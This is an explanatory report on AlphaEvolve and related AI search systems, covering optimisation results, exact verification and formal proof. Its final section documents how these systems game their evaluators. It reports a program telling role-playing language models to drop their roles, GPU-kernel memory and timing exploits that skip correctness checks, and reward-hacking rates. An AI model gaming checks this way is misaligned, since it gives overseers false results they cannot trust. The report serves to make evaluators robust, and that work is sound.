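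The last step is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on the simulator being realistic. But it is still a measurement, and outsiders can't repeat it without Google's machines and workloads. Novikov and colleagues chose this formula over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and is short enough for engineers to read and debug.

### Processor kernels

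A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one heavily used operation on a specialised chip. To multiply large matrices, a kernel divides them into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the block sizes in a kernel used to train Gemini. The rule doesn't change the mathematical operation, so a bad choice makes the kernel slower but not incorrect.

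Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real users, ran the search on half of them and kept the other half for testing. The rule it found made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the engineers' rule did, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

A held-out test is worth running because a high score during the search may not carry over to new inputs. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied four open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve and rescored their programming-contest solutions on private tests. Two of the four had fitted their programs too closely to the public tests on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, a system called ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606.

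AlphaEvolve also worked on FlashAttention, a kernel for the central operation in most language models. It edited low-level code produced by a compiler, so any edit could introduce an error. The evaluator ran the old and new code on random inputs and compared the outputs. As with AlphaDev's VarInt decoder, passing was evidence of correctness but not proof, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The kernel became 32 per cent faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs became 15 per cent faster.

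The experts' confirmation covers far more than the random tests did, but readers have to trust the experts' judgement because Novikov and colleagues don't publish the argument behind it.

### Circuits

AlphaEvolve rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU, removing some unnecessary bits to save space and power. A mistake in a finished chip is hard to fix, so the new circuit had to pass what Novikov and colleagues call "robust verification methods", which they don't describe further. TPU designers also confirmed that the change was correct. AlphaEvolve suggested the change in Verilog, the designers' usual language, which made it easier to review.

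This was a modest success, because the synthesis tools that later turn the Verilog into a network of logic gates made the same saving independently. By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. In a review of its first year, Novikov and colleagues reported that a circuit design proposed by AlphaEvolve had gone into the next generation of the chip. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called the design counterintuitive, which makes thorough verification more important. Novikov and colleagues don't say how the designers checked it, or whether it is the same circuit that lost its unnecessary bits.

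### Other uses reported in 2026

The same review lists many other uses, including these:

| Use | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less write amplification (data written to storage relative to the original request) |
| Compiling software | Nearly 9% less storage space |
| DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Power grids | A model finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
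| Google's Willow quantum processor | Circuits with one-tenth of the error |
| Predicting natural disasters | 5% higher accuracy |
| Klarna, payments | One large model trains twice as fast |
| FM Logistic, deliveries | Routing 10.4% more efficient |
| Schrödinger, chemistry software | Models train and run about four times as fast |

Some of these results are easier to check than others. Anyone with the map can add up the length of a delivery route, and a proposed setting for a power grid either satisfies the equations or doesn't. But the measured accuracy of DNA sequencing depends on the samples. The review gives the gains but few details of how anyone validated them.

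Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave a much fuller account in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that it can't read, but it is very slow. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to make three of its basic operations 2.5, 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

For the first operation, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate on them, decrypted the results and compared them with the right answers. An early version tested only some of the values in a small lookup table, so the researchers extended it to test them all. For the other two operations, the evaluator used a hidden set of encrypted inputs with known outputs. A separate check required any new encryption settings to keep the standard level of security.

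Choosing what to time was also difficult. When the researchers scored a single multiplication routine, the improvements didn't make the full operation faster. They then let AlphaEvolve change more of the code and scored the full operation, and its running time fell from 10 milliseconds to 5.6.

The largest single gain came from removing a step that converted numbers from one format to another. This is safe because the numbers at that point are always between 0 and 255, and the existing format can represent all of them exactly. But if programmers later changed the surrounding code to allow larger numbers, the code without this step could give wrong answers, and tests designed for the old range might miss the errors.

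A programmer reviews the best code before it goes into the library. Gorantala and colleagues would like to reduce this work with a tool that automatically checks whether the new code is equivalent to the old, but they call this an unsolved research problem. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes a related approach for quantum algorithms used to model fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. The approach combines teams of AI agents with formal verification, which proves mathematically that an algorithm meets its specification instead of testing it on sample inputs.

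## Turning a numerical score into an exact result

Many of AlphaEvolve's mathematical scores are decimals, and computers round decimals. The usual 64-bit floating-point format keeps about 16 significant digits. Suppose two spheres of radius 1 have centres 2 − 10⁻¹⁷ apart. They overlap, but the computer stores the distance as exactly 2, so a program that checks for overlaps wrongly passes the pair, even though its code contains no mistake.

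Some results still beat the previous record after rounding errors are corrected. AlphaEvolve packed 26 circles into a square of side 1, with radii that add up to about 2.635983; the previous record was 2.634. If rounding has hidden overlaps of less than two billionths, shrinking every radius by a billionth removes them and lowers the total by only 0.000000026. But when the score is the number of spheres in an arrangement, one overlapping pair invalidates the record.

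### Scores that a program can compute exactly

One remedy is to restrict the search to objects whose scores can be computed exactly, as AlphaTensor did with its integer coefficients. Georgiev and colleagues did the same for a problem about functions.

Let f be a function that is never negative and is zero outside the interval (−1/4, 1/4). Its *self-convolution* is:

(f∗f)(t) = ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx

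If f describes how likely each value of a random number is, f∗f does the same for the sum of two such numbers. The *first autocorrelation problem* is to find C, the greatest lower bound on the ratio of the peak of f∗f to the square of the area under f. The ratio for any single function is therefore an upper bound on C. C is related to the size of Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which different pairs always have different sums.

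For an arbitrary f, a program can't compute f∗f at every t. If it samples only some values of t, it may miss a narrow spike and report a ratio that is too low. Step functions avoid this problem. If f is constant on each of n equal intervals, every pair of steps adds a triangle to f∗f, and the corners of these triangles lie on an evenly spaced grid. f∗f is therefore a straight line between neighboring grid points. A straight line segment is always highest at one of its ends, so the program can find the peak by checking only the grid points.

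The simplest example is f = 1 on the whole interval, with an area of 1/2. Its self-convolution rises in a straight line from 0 at t = −1/2 to 1/2 at t = 0, then falls back to 0 at t = 1/2. The ratio is (1/2) / (1/2)² = 2, so C is at most 2.

Two steps do better. Let f be 1 on the left half and 2 on the right half, which gives an area of 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/4. The self-convolution is 0 at t = −1/2 and t = 1/2, and its other grid values are:

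- at t = −1/4: 1 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/4
- at t = 0: (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) × 1/4 = 1
- at t = 1/4: 2 × 2 × 1/4 = 1

The peak is 1, so the ratio is 1 / (3/4)² = 16/9, or about 1.778. *EvoDuet* (2026) gives the general formula for n steps with heights h₁ to hₙ:

2n × maxₖ (h∗h)ₖ / (h₁ + … + hₙ)²

Here (h∗h)ₖ is the sum of all products hᵢhⱼ whose positions i and j add up to k. Computing the final ratio takes only addition, multiplication and one division. A program can recompute it exactly even from heights that a computer has rounded, because every finite 64-bit number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two.

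A step function with only ten steps can beat π/2, or about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured was the best possible ratio. The record before AlphaEvolve was 1.50992. In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had first reached 1.5053 with 600 steps, then 1.5032 after the team suggested an optimization method from the earlier research. Georgiev and colleagues found that the cheapest way to beat the old record was to run a small language model many times, which cost a few dollars.

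By May 2026, AI agents on EinsteinArena had lowered the bound further, from 1.5028629 to 1.5028609. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a public platform where agents submit solutions to open problems and build on one another's work. To take first place, a submission must beat the leader by a minimum amount, partly so that rounding differences between computers can't change the ranking.

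Step functions also allow exact scores when the score requires an integral. In the second autocorrelation problem, the score depends on the area under the square of f∗f. According to *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a straight segment of f∗f with width Δ and end heights u and v contributes exactly Δ(u² + uv + v²)/3. AlphaEvolve used a function with 50,000 steps to raise the lower bound in this problem from 0.88922 to 0.961. When Georgiev and colleagues allowed arbitrary functions on another problem of this kind, AlphaEvolve found some for which numerical integration gave falsely good scores.

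As with AlphaTensor, restricting the candidates can exclude good ones. Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of points and lines in which as many points as possible lie on lines. Rounding makes it impossible to tell whether a point is on a line or just next to it, so they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. Some arrangements don't fit on such a grid, so this search can't find them.

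### From a near-solution to an exact one

The *kissing number* in a given dimension is the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. It is 6 for circles in the plane and 12 for ordinary spheres. In 11 dimensions nobody knows the exact number, and the best known arrangement before AlphaEvolve had 592 spheres.

Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres and had AlphaEvolve choose a direction for each. The evaluator placed the centres at distance 2 from the origin, so that every sphere touched the central one. Each pair of centres separated by a distance d less than 2 added a penalty of 2 − d. The sum of these penalties is the *loss*, which is zero for a valid arrangement.

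If every sphere has some room to move, a search can reach a computed loss of zero. Otherwise, rounding usually leaves a small positive loss. Georgiev and colleagues found that once the loss was below about 10⁻²⁰, they could use simple mathematical results to turn the arrangement into an exact one. Measuring such a small loss directly takes arithmetic with more digits than the 64-bit standard, because 64-bit floating-point numbers just below 2 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart.

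For the final proof, Novikov and colleagues used a lemma about points that don't have to be at distance 2 from the origin:

*If the smallest distance between any two of the points is at least the largest distance of any point from the origin, and no point is at the origin, then unit spheres centred in the same directions at distance 2 form a valid arrangement.*

To prove it, take two of the points, x and y, and draw the triangle they form with the origin. By assumption, the side between x and y is at least as long as each of the other two sides. The largest angle of a triangle lies opposite its longest side, so the angle at the origin is at least as large as the other two. The three angles add up to 180°, so the angle at the origin is at least 60°.

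Sliding both points along their rays until each is at distance 2 from the origin keeps the angle θ between them the same and makes the distance between them 4 sin(θ/2). Since θ is at least 60°, this distance is at least 4 sin 30° = 2, so the two unit spheres don't overlap. If x and y lie on one line through the origin, there is no triangle. In that case they can't be on the same side of the origin, because the distance between them would be less than the larger of their distances from the origin. They must be on opposite sides, so the centers of the spheres end up 4 apart.

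With the lemma, the coordinates can be whole numbers. Five circles fit easily around a central one, for example at the corners of a regular pentagon. Scaling the pentagon to a radius of 100 and rounding the coordinates gives (100, 0), (31, 95), (−81, 59), (−81, −59) and (31, −95). The largest squared distance from the origin is 10,042 and the smallest squared distance between two points is 13,786. Because the second number is larger, the lemma proves that the arrangement is valid.

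The same test can reject valid arrangements. Six circles fit around a central one, but only if neighbouring directions are exactly 60° apart. Two points in the plane with whole-number coordinates never form this angle at the origin, because its tangent, √3, is irrational, so no six such points can pass. Any arrangement that passes is valid, but the test works best when an arrangement has some spare room or fits on a whole-number grid.

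AlphaEvolve's certificate is a list of 593 points in 11 dimensions with integer coordinates. To check it, a program computes the squared distances between all 175,528 pairs of points and confirms that the smallest is at least as large as the largest squared distance from any point to the origin. The certificate raised the lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

Agents on EinsteinArena soon beat that record, reaching 594 and then 604. For 594, one agent reduced the loss from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰ and found that most of the inner products, which determine the angles between the points, were very close to small whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1. Setting them to exact values made the arrangement provably valid. The platform's checker uses exact arithmetic for whole numbers, which rules out accepting an invalid arrangement. For decimals it uses 30 to 80 digits, which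 makes that error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The lower bound was still 604 in September 2026, according to *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026). The table in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (2024) lists 868 as the best upper bound, so the true number could be much higher.

A near-solution does not always lead to an exact one. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) presents a valid arrangement of 841 spheres in 12 dimensions and an almost valid one of 842. The closest directions in the 842-sphere arrangement are about 59.94° apart, just under the required 60°, and attempts to remove the last overlaps had failed.

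For very large arrangements, even an exact check of every pair takes too long. In *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report new records in 19 different dimensions, found by an autonomous research system. Their arrangement in 49 dimensions has 52,430,156 spheres, which form more than 10¹⁵ pairs. They first proved general facts about the underlying structure, which left far fewer cases for a computer to check.

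### Guaranteed bounds

When a score can't be computed exactly, a program may still be able to prove that the score is at least a certain value. The area of a disc of radius 1 shows the difference between such a guarantee and an estimate. On a grid of squares with sides of 0.1, 276 squares lie entirely inside the disc, so its area is at least 2.76. Counting the squares whose centres are inside gives 316, or an estimated area of 3.16. This is closer to the true area of about 3.14 but exceeds it, so an estimate like this can't serve as a lower bound.

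Georgiev and colleagues made the same distinction in a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem. The task is to find the largest solid that can move through a corridor with two right-angled turns, one horizontal and one vertical. AlphaEvolve proposed a path of small shifts and rotations. The evaluator then started with a solid that filled the corridor and removed every part that would leave the corridor at some point along the path.

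To turn this into a guarantee, the team represented the solid as a cloud of points and made every step of the path very small. If a point is farther from the wall than it can move in one step, it can't leave the corridor during that step. The team used the points that provably stayed inside to count only the small cells that stayed inside completely. Standard geometry software was unsuitable because its errors built up over thousands of intersections.

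The volume is provably at least 1.81 and is estimated at 1.84. Two earlier designs had estimated volumes of 1.7391 and 1.7699. Georgiev and colleagues say only that they believe theirs is larger, which is appropriately cautious because the figures for the earlier designs come from sampling.

*Interval arithmetic* provides guarantees for many other calculations. The program replaces each number with a range that contains it, always rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. For example, it might store 1/3 as the range from 0.333 to 0.334. Multiplying by 3 gives a range from 0.999 to 1.002, which contains the right answer, 1. Yang and colleagues used this method to settle the last inequalities for their 25-dimensional arrangement.

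In *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents*, Kim and Pilanci (2026) used it to prove a lower bound on the first autocorrelation constant. Such a bound has to hold for every function f, so they replaced the functions with a larger set of mathematical objects that satisfy simpler constraints. Every f corresponds to an object in this set, so if no object scores below some value, no function does either.

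The next step is to prove a minimum without trusting the software that found it. Suppose x + 2y ≥ 4 and 2x + y ≥ 5, and we want to prove that x + y ≥ 3. Adding the constraints gives 3x + 3y ≥ 9, and dividing by 3 gives the result. The multipliers, 1/3 for each constraint, are a certificate. Kim and Pilanci's certificates are much longer lists of multipliers, which they checked with interval arithmetic.

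Kim and Pilanci raised the lower bound from 1.28 to 1.2937, so C lies between 1.2937 and 1.5028609. One AI agent proposed new constraints, and another looked for functions that violated them, because a false constraint could exclude the best function and make the bound wrong. Kim and Pilanci themselves reviewed the arguments for the constraints but didn't formalise them, so this part of the result still depends on human judgement.

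### Proving a pattern for every prime

As with the Olympiad tiles, a pattern that holds at every size tested may fail at others. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it equals 41². Georgiev and colleagues faced the same problem when they used AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode to look for *finite-field Kakeya sets*.

Arithmetic modulo a prime p uses only the numbers 0 to p − 1, so a d-dimensional grid has pᵈ points. A Kakeya set is a collection of these points that contains a complete line in every direction. For example, the plane modulo 3 has nine points and four directions, and its smallest Kakeya set has seven points. The problem is to make such sets as small as possible for every prime.

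The score was the average size over many large primes. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction based on the squares modulo p. It works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and its size is:

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. The previous best formula had the same first two terms plus an unspecified error of at most a constant times p, so the improvement is small.

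AlphaEvolve had supplied only a program. The team gave it to Deep Think, Google's AI system for long mathematical reasoning, which derived the formula and a proof of it. Comparing the formula with the actual sizes for several primes gave the team some confidence in the proof. To be certain, they used AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, to rewrite one proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics whose checker verifies every step by fixed logical rules.

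This worked in three dimensions because the proof, though long, was fairly elementary and consisted mostly of counting points and subtracting those counted twice. AlphaProof also needed every fact the proof relied on to be in mathlib, Lean's library of existing mathematics.

In four dimensions, automation stopped after Deep Think's proof. The size of AlphaEvolve's construction is:

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 + an error of at most a constant times p^1.5

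The error comes from elliptic curves, such as y² = x³ + ax + b. The number of points on such a curve modulo p varies irregularly from one prime to the next, so the team had no exact formula to compare with the measured sizes. A few measurements couldn't have refuted the formula they did have, because it doesn't specify the constant in the error term. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so people had to check it by hand. They also checked the five-dimensional proof by hand, where the error is at most a constant times p^2.5.

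The four-dimensional construction was close to one already in the literature, which AlphaEvolve hadn't been given explicitly. For a related problem about *Nikodym sets*, AlphaEvolve produced complicated surfaces that Deep Think had difficulty analysing. The mathematicians simplified the idea by hand and found a better construction, which Terence Tao wrote up in a separate paper. In the first-year review by Novikov and colleagues, Tao said that seeing the likely best examples helps mathematicians find rigorous proofs "more readily".

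### Formal proof in 2026

In 2025, Georgiev and colleagues wrote that the full route from discovery to formal proof was possible only in rare cases. In 2026, several projects used formal proof in the search or in its final check.

*Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) accepts a better constant only with a proof that Lean has checked. Every accepted constant is therefore already proved, but this requirement can make progress harder. One experiment used ShinkaEvolve on the Korenblum constant from complex analysis. Of 103 programs, 88 passed with the starting value of 0.3554 and 15 failed. None proved a better value, because the language model made only cosmetic changes and never tried a different proof structure. The model had no access to tools in this experiment, which may have limited its results.

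*Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) applies the approach to running times. Its language models propose evolutionary algorithms, state bounds on how long the algorithms take and prove these bounds in Lean. Unlike AlphaDev's measurements, the bounds don't depend on a particular processor, but they describe an idealised algorithm and can't replace timing the real program.

Other projects start from an open problem instead of a construction. Kim and Pilanci cite one that used an AI agent and Lean to solve 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. In October, ten agents run by the company Vals AI took 15 hours to write a computer-checked proof that seven electrons on a sphere settle with one at each pole and five around the equator, according to WATTBA's *Tien AI-agents leveren in vijftien uur een computerbewijs voor een puzzel* (2026).

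Lean can also certify that something doesn't exist. Ganesh (2026), in *Climbing the SkyLadder*, studied Kochen–Specker sets, which are sets of directions used to show that quantum measurements can't simply reveal values fixed in advance. Earlier searches had shown that such a set needs at least 24 directions in three-dimensional space. An AI agent wrote a faster search, which ran on a laptop and found no set with 24, so the minimum is at least 25.

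A search that finds nothing might have missed something, so Ganesh needed proof that the search had covered every case. The search saved evidence for each of the 1,748,733 structures it had to consider at size 24, and separate programs checked this evidence. A Lean proof shows that these checkers are sound, so mistakes in the search code can't produce a false result. According to Ganesh, people still have to trust the mathematical specification, Lean and its library, the compiled checkers, the handling of the certificate files and the program that combines the logs.

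## How a search exploits errors in its evaluator

An evaluator can judge nearly every candidate correctly and still produce a false winner. Suppose that one candidate in 100,000 triggers a bug and gets a falsely high score. A search that submits a million candidates will hit the bug about ten times, and if the false scores are higher than every correct score, those candidates will rank above all the others. The chance that all million candidates miss the bug is about 1 in 22,000.

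People might use the same evaluator for years without a problem. Someone who wrote ten candidates by hand would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the bug. A search is far more likely to hit it because it tries so many candidates, and it then keeps the candidate that hit the bug because it selects for the highest scores.

A search can exploit an error in its evaluator without any intent to cheat. Random edits can trigger a bug by chance, and local search will keep the result because it selects only by score. A language model can make the problem worse, since it can write code aimed at a weak point in the evaluator. The rate may then be much higher than one in 100,000.

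In an evolutionary search, exploits also spread. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how a single program with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that later programs inherit its exploit. This happened in experiments reported in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026). In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced.

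Scoring the winning program again often doesn't reveal that it exploits an error in the evaluator, because the program usually triggers the same error and gets the same score. Rescoring is better at catching a running time that was good by luck, since the second measurement will probably be slower.

### Errors in numerical calculations

Georgiev and colleagues ran into exploits on the very first problem they gave to AlphaEvolve. It concerns how well a function f overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. For a shift of t, the overlap is:

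∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx

The score is the smallest overlap over all t between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the area under f. Mathematicians had already found a function that scores about 0.37 and proved that none can score more than 0.411.

AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Every attempt eventually produced a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score.

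Suppose an integration routine estimates the area under a curve f from 1,000 evenly spaced samples between 0 and 1. If f is 1 within a billionth of each sample point and 0 everywhere else, every sample is 1 and the routine reports an area of 1, although the true area is about two millionths. The routine can also miss area between the samples. If the two integrals in a ratio have different errors, the ratio can be far too high.

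The evaluator also scored thousands of simple transformations of each proposed function, and each one gave the search another chance to hit an error. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with limited heights and steps of a fixed width. A program could then calculate the integrals exactly, as in the autocorrelation problems.

A search can also exploit an evaluator's tolerance for rounding errors. In a post copied on Neon Vagabond's *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao called AlphaEvolve "extremely good" at finding exploits in the team's verification code. One task was to find a polygon in which each corner is the same distance from four other corners. The first evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal.

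If the tolerance is a billionth, a program could squeeze several corners into a cluster less than a billionth across. The distances from any other corner to those in the cluster would differ by less than a billionth, so the evaluator would treat them as equal. A check in exact arithmetic has no tolerance to exploit.

### Conditions tested only at sample points

Some problems require a condition to hold at infinitely many points, such as a function being positive everywhere, but a program that samples the function can test only finitely many of them. Georgiev and colleagues list this gap among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited.

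A small example shows why a search tends to find the gaps in its evaluator. The task is to find the smallest c for which x² − x + c is never negative. The curve is lowest at x = 1/2, where its height is c − 1/4, so the right answer is 0.25.

If the evaluator tests only whole numbers, c = 0 passes, because x² − x is zero or more at every whole number. If it tests multiples of 0.4 instead, the smallest value that passes is 0.24. This looks like a slight improvement on 0.25, but the curve's height at x = 0.5 is −0.01. A finer grid would make the error smaller, but a search for the smallest c will still return a value that is too low if the grid misses x = 0.5.

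Georgiev and colleagues faced a trade-off between speed and reliability in a problem where a function had to stop being negative as close to zero as possible and stay nonnegative after that. An evaluator that misses a later negative value gives the function too good a score. The team tried a fast evaluator they call "leaky", which used ordinary rounded arithmetic, and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions.

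Another problem required finding the largest or smallest size of a polynomial on a circle. The evaluator sampled points around the circle, and the team rechecked the finished polynomials with more points. The second check makes a serious error less likely, but it doesn't rule out a more extreme value between two samples.

### Unexpected return values

An evaluator also has to handle whatever a candidate program returns. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. The paper calls exploits a "frequent failure pattern" and mentions programs that got a high score by returning an unexpected type of data.

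One mathematician found that a program had defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Python allows this because its length function calls a method that the object's class can define. Suppose an evaluator checks each point in a list and then uses the reported length as the score. A program could return an object that supplies ten valid points but reports a length of 1,000. The evaluator could prevent this by copying the points into an ordinary list and counting them itself.

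The special value "not a number" can cause a similar failure. An evaluator for sphere arrangements might reject any pair of centres less than 2 apart. If a program returns "not a number" for the coordinates, the distance is also "not a number", which does not count as less than 2, so the evaluator does not reject the pair.

The AlphaEvolve team added an AI agent that looked for known loopholes before each experiment. It caught many common ones, but new exploits still appeared during the searches. One participant said that runs that seemed to be doing well were often cheating. Participants typically watched a short trial run, fixed what went wrong and started again.

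A missing size check caused problems in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), which used the open-source system OpenEvolve to search for better eviction policies. A language model's KV cache stores intermediate results for the text it has processed so far, and an eviction policy decides what to discard when space is limited.

Each program returned a list of items to keep, but the evaluator never checked the list's length. A program that keeps more items than the limit allows has an advantage because it loses less information. The search found a program that does nothing, which the researchers call a "no-op". They added the missing check, corrected the evolved programs and tested them again on the full benchmark.

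The researchers then found a second exploit in another run, discarded its score, and reported an earlier program instead. They also found that OpenEvolve didn't enforce the markers meant to limit which code the search can change.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Even a correctly calculated score can reward the wrong thing. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* gives the example of a score that adds several parts together, where AlphaEvolve may raise one easy part without improving the rest. It may also break a rule if the penalty is smaller than the gain, as in the graph example, where adding an edge gained more points than the resulting triangle lost.

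Trivial solutions are a related problem. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for a counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture, an inequality about patterns in networks. Any constant function makes the two sides equal, which is as close as a function can get to a counterexample without being one. The team therefore penalized nearly constant functions. AlphaEvolve didn't find a counterexample.

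### A language model inside the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues also ran two artificial experiments in which the evaluator contained language models. In the first, programs had to identify hidden mathematical functions. Each correct answer earned 1,000 units. A program could spend 1 unit to get the function's value at one point, or 10 units to put a question to an "oracle", a language model that knew the function. The game ended after five wrong answers.

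The evaluator tested each program on about 100 functions, which required hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the team used a very cheap model as the oracle. They told it to answer simple questions without revealing the function.

At first, the programs asked the oracle sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later programs phrased their questions so that the oracle sometimes repeated the formula in its answer. In one case, the oracle began by discussing whether 1/(x + 6) was periodic, which revealed the formula. Programs could then get a formula worth 1,000 units for as little as 10, and the best programs were those that got the oracle to reveal it fastest.

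The team then allowed the oracle to answer only "yes" or "no", and counted anything else as "yes", so a single answer could no longer contain a formula. But the cheap model often gave wrong answers, especially to hard questions about complicated functions. The programs still did better than those that couldn't call language models, but they were less reliable than the team had hoped.

The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three doors and three guards. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only if the question is about the prize behind Door A. The doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. A program can ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens a door.

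Three cheap language models played the guards. The evaluator ran each program on all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes and scored it by the average amount won.

AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that would always win $110 if the guards followed their rules. But it earned only $83, compared with an average of $70 for opening a door at random, because the models playing the guards often gave wrong answers to questions such as "If I asked you whether P is true, would you say yes?"

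AlphaEvolve then reworded its questions to make them clearer, which raised the score to $94. After that, its programs began to manipulate the models, for example by telling them to drop their roles and answer truthfully. The score rose in steps to the full $110. In its code comments, AlphaEvolve correctly identified the unreliable guards as the problem.

If the guards had followed their rules, the logical strategy would have earned the maximum and no exploit could have beaten it. But the strategy earned $27 less than that in the evaluator, so a program that manipulated the guards could earn more.

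If an evaluator has a loophole and also scores good candidates too low, the search is more likely to select an exploit. This is a reason to test evaluators on known good solutions as well as bad ones.

### Exploits in GPU kernels

Many of the best-documented exploits come from attempts to speed up kernels for graphics processors (GPUs). The evaluator typically runs a trusted reference version, compares its output with the candidate's and measures how long the candidate takes.

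In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that the system was exploiting the evaluator.

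*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports that Sakana confirmed its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologized, said it had made the evaluator more robust and promised to revise its paper and results.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a memory exploit among the common problems with KernelBench, the lab's benchmark for AI-written kernels. Such an exploit can work like this:

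1. The evaluator runs the reference version, which leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory.
2. The evaluator releases that memory without erasing it.
3. The candidate asks for space for its own output and gets the same piece of memory.
4. The candidate does nothing and returns the memory as it is.

A kernel can pass the correctness check with a measured time close to zero if the output being checked is the reference output itself. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) notes that a kernel that writes only part of its output can also pass this way. The project's evaluator isolates the reference output from the candidate kernel.

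Other exploits take advantage of how the evaluator measures time or checks who did the work. The first three in this table come from *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) and the other two from *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026):

| What the candidate does | Why it can pass |
|---|---|
| Calculates the answer once and returns a stored copy afterwards | The timed runs repeat the same task |
| Returns an object that calculates the answer only during the comparison | The comparison isn't part of the measured time |
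| Does the work on the first run and nothing on the timed runs | The first run has already filled in the right output |
| Calls the existing library routine | The output is correct, though the kernel isn't new |
| Includes a new kernel but never runs it, or ignores its result | Other code produces the correct output |

The kernel that did nothing on the timed runs may have resulted from an ordinary programming mistake. It didn't pass on the "stream", the queue that determines which work the GPU records and repeats. The evaluator scored the mistake as highly as it would have scored a deliberate trick.

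The candidates that call a library routine or ignore their own kernel produce correct answers, but they don't meet the specification, which required a new kernel. Comparing outputs can't reveal this, because the output would be the same either way.

Stored answers also explain some of the results in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), where early runs reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times. The researchers then added rules against such tricks to every agent's instructions. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* describes similar instructions but doesn't count them as enforcement, because an agent might not follow them.

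### How often it happens

The highest figures come from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which tested three leading models in five set-ups. The agents could see their scores on public tests, and the researchers also scored the programs on private ones. On KernelBench, 73.8 per cent of the optimizations raised the public score without improving the private one. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems, the figure was 46.8 per cent. The rate rose with more searching, from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100.

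These figures don't show how often agents bypassed a check. *SpecBench* (2026), which includes the same study, defines reward hacking as any improvement on the public measure without one on the private measure. This definition covers programs that fit the public tests too closely as well as those that exploit a bug.

Oved and colleagues measured something narrower. They looked at the best program from each run of three evolutionary systems and checked whether it had actually done the task:

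| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs where the best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | A schedule with only 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data transfers | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data transfers | A plan with false prices | 2 of 113 |
| Serving a language model | A system that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
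| Placing points in a triangle | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The two mathematical tasks had no exploits, and their evaluators were the ones that checked the output properly. For example, the evaluator for the triangle problem rejects a result unless every point is inside the triangle.

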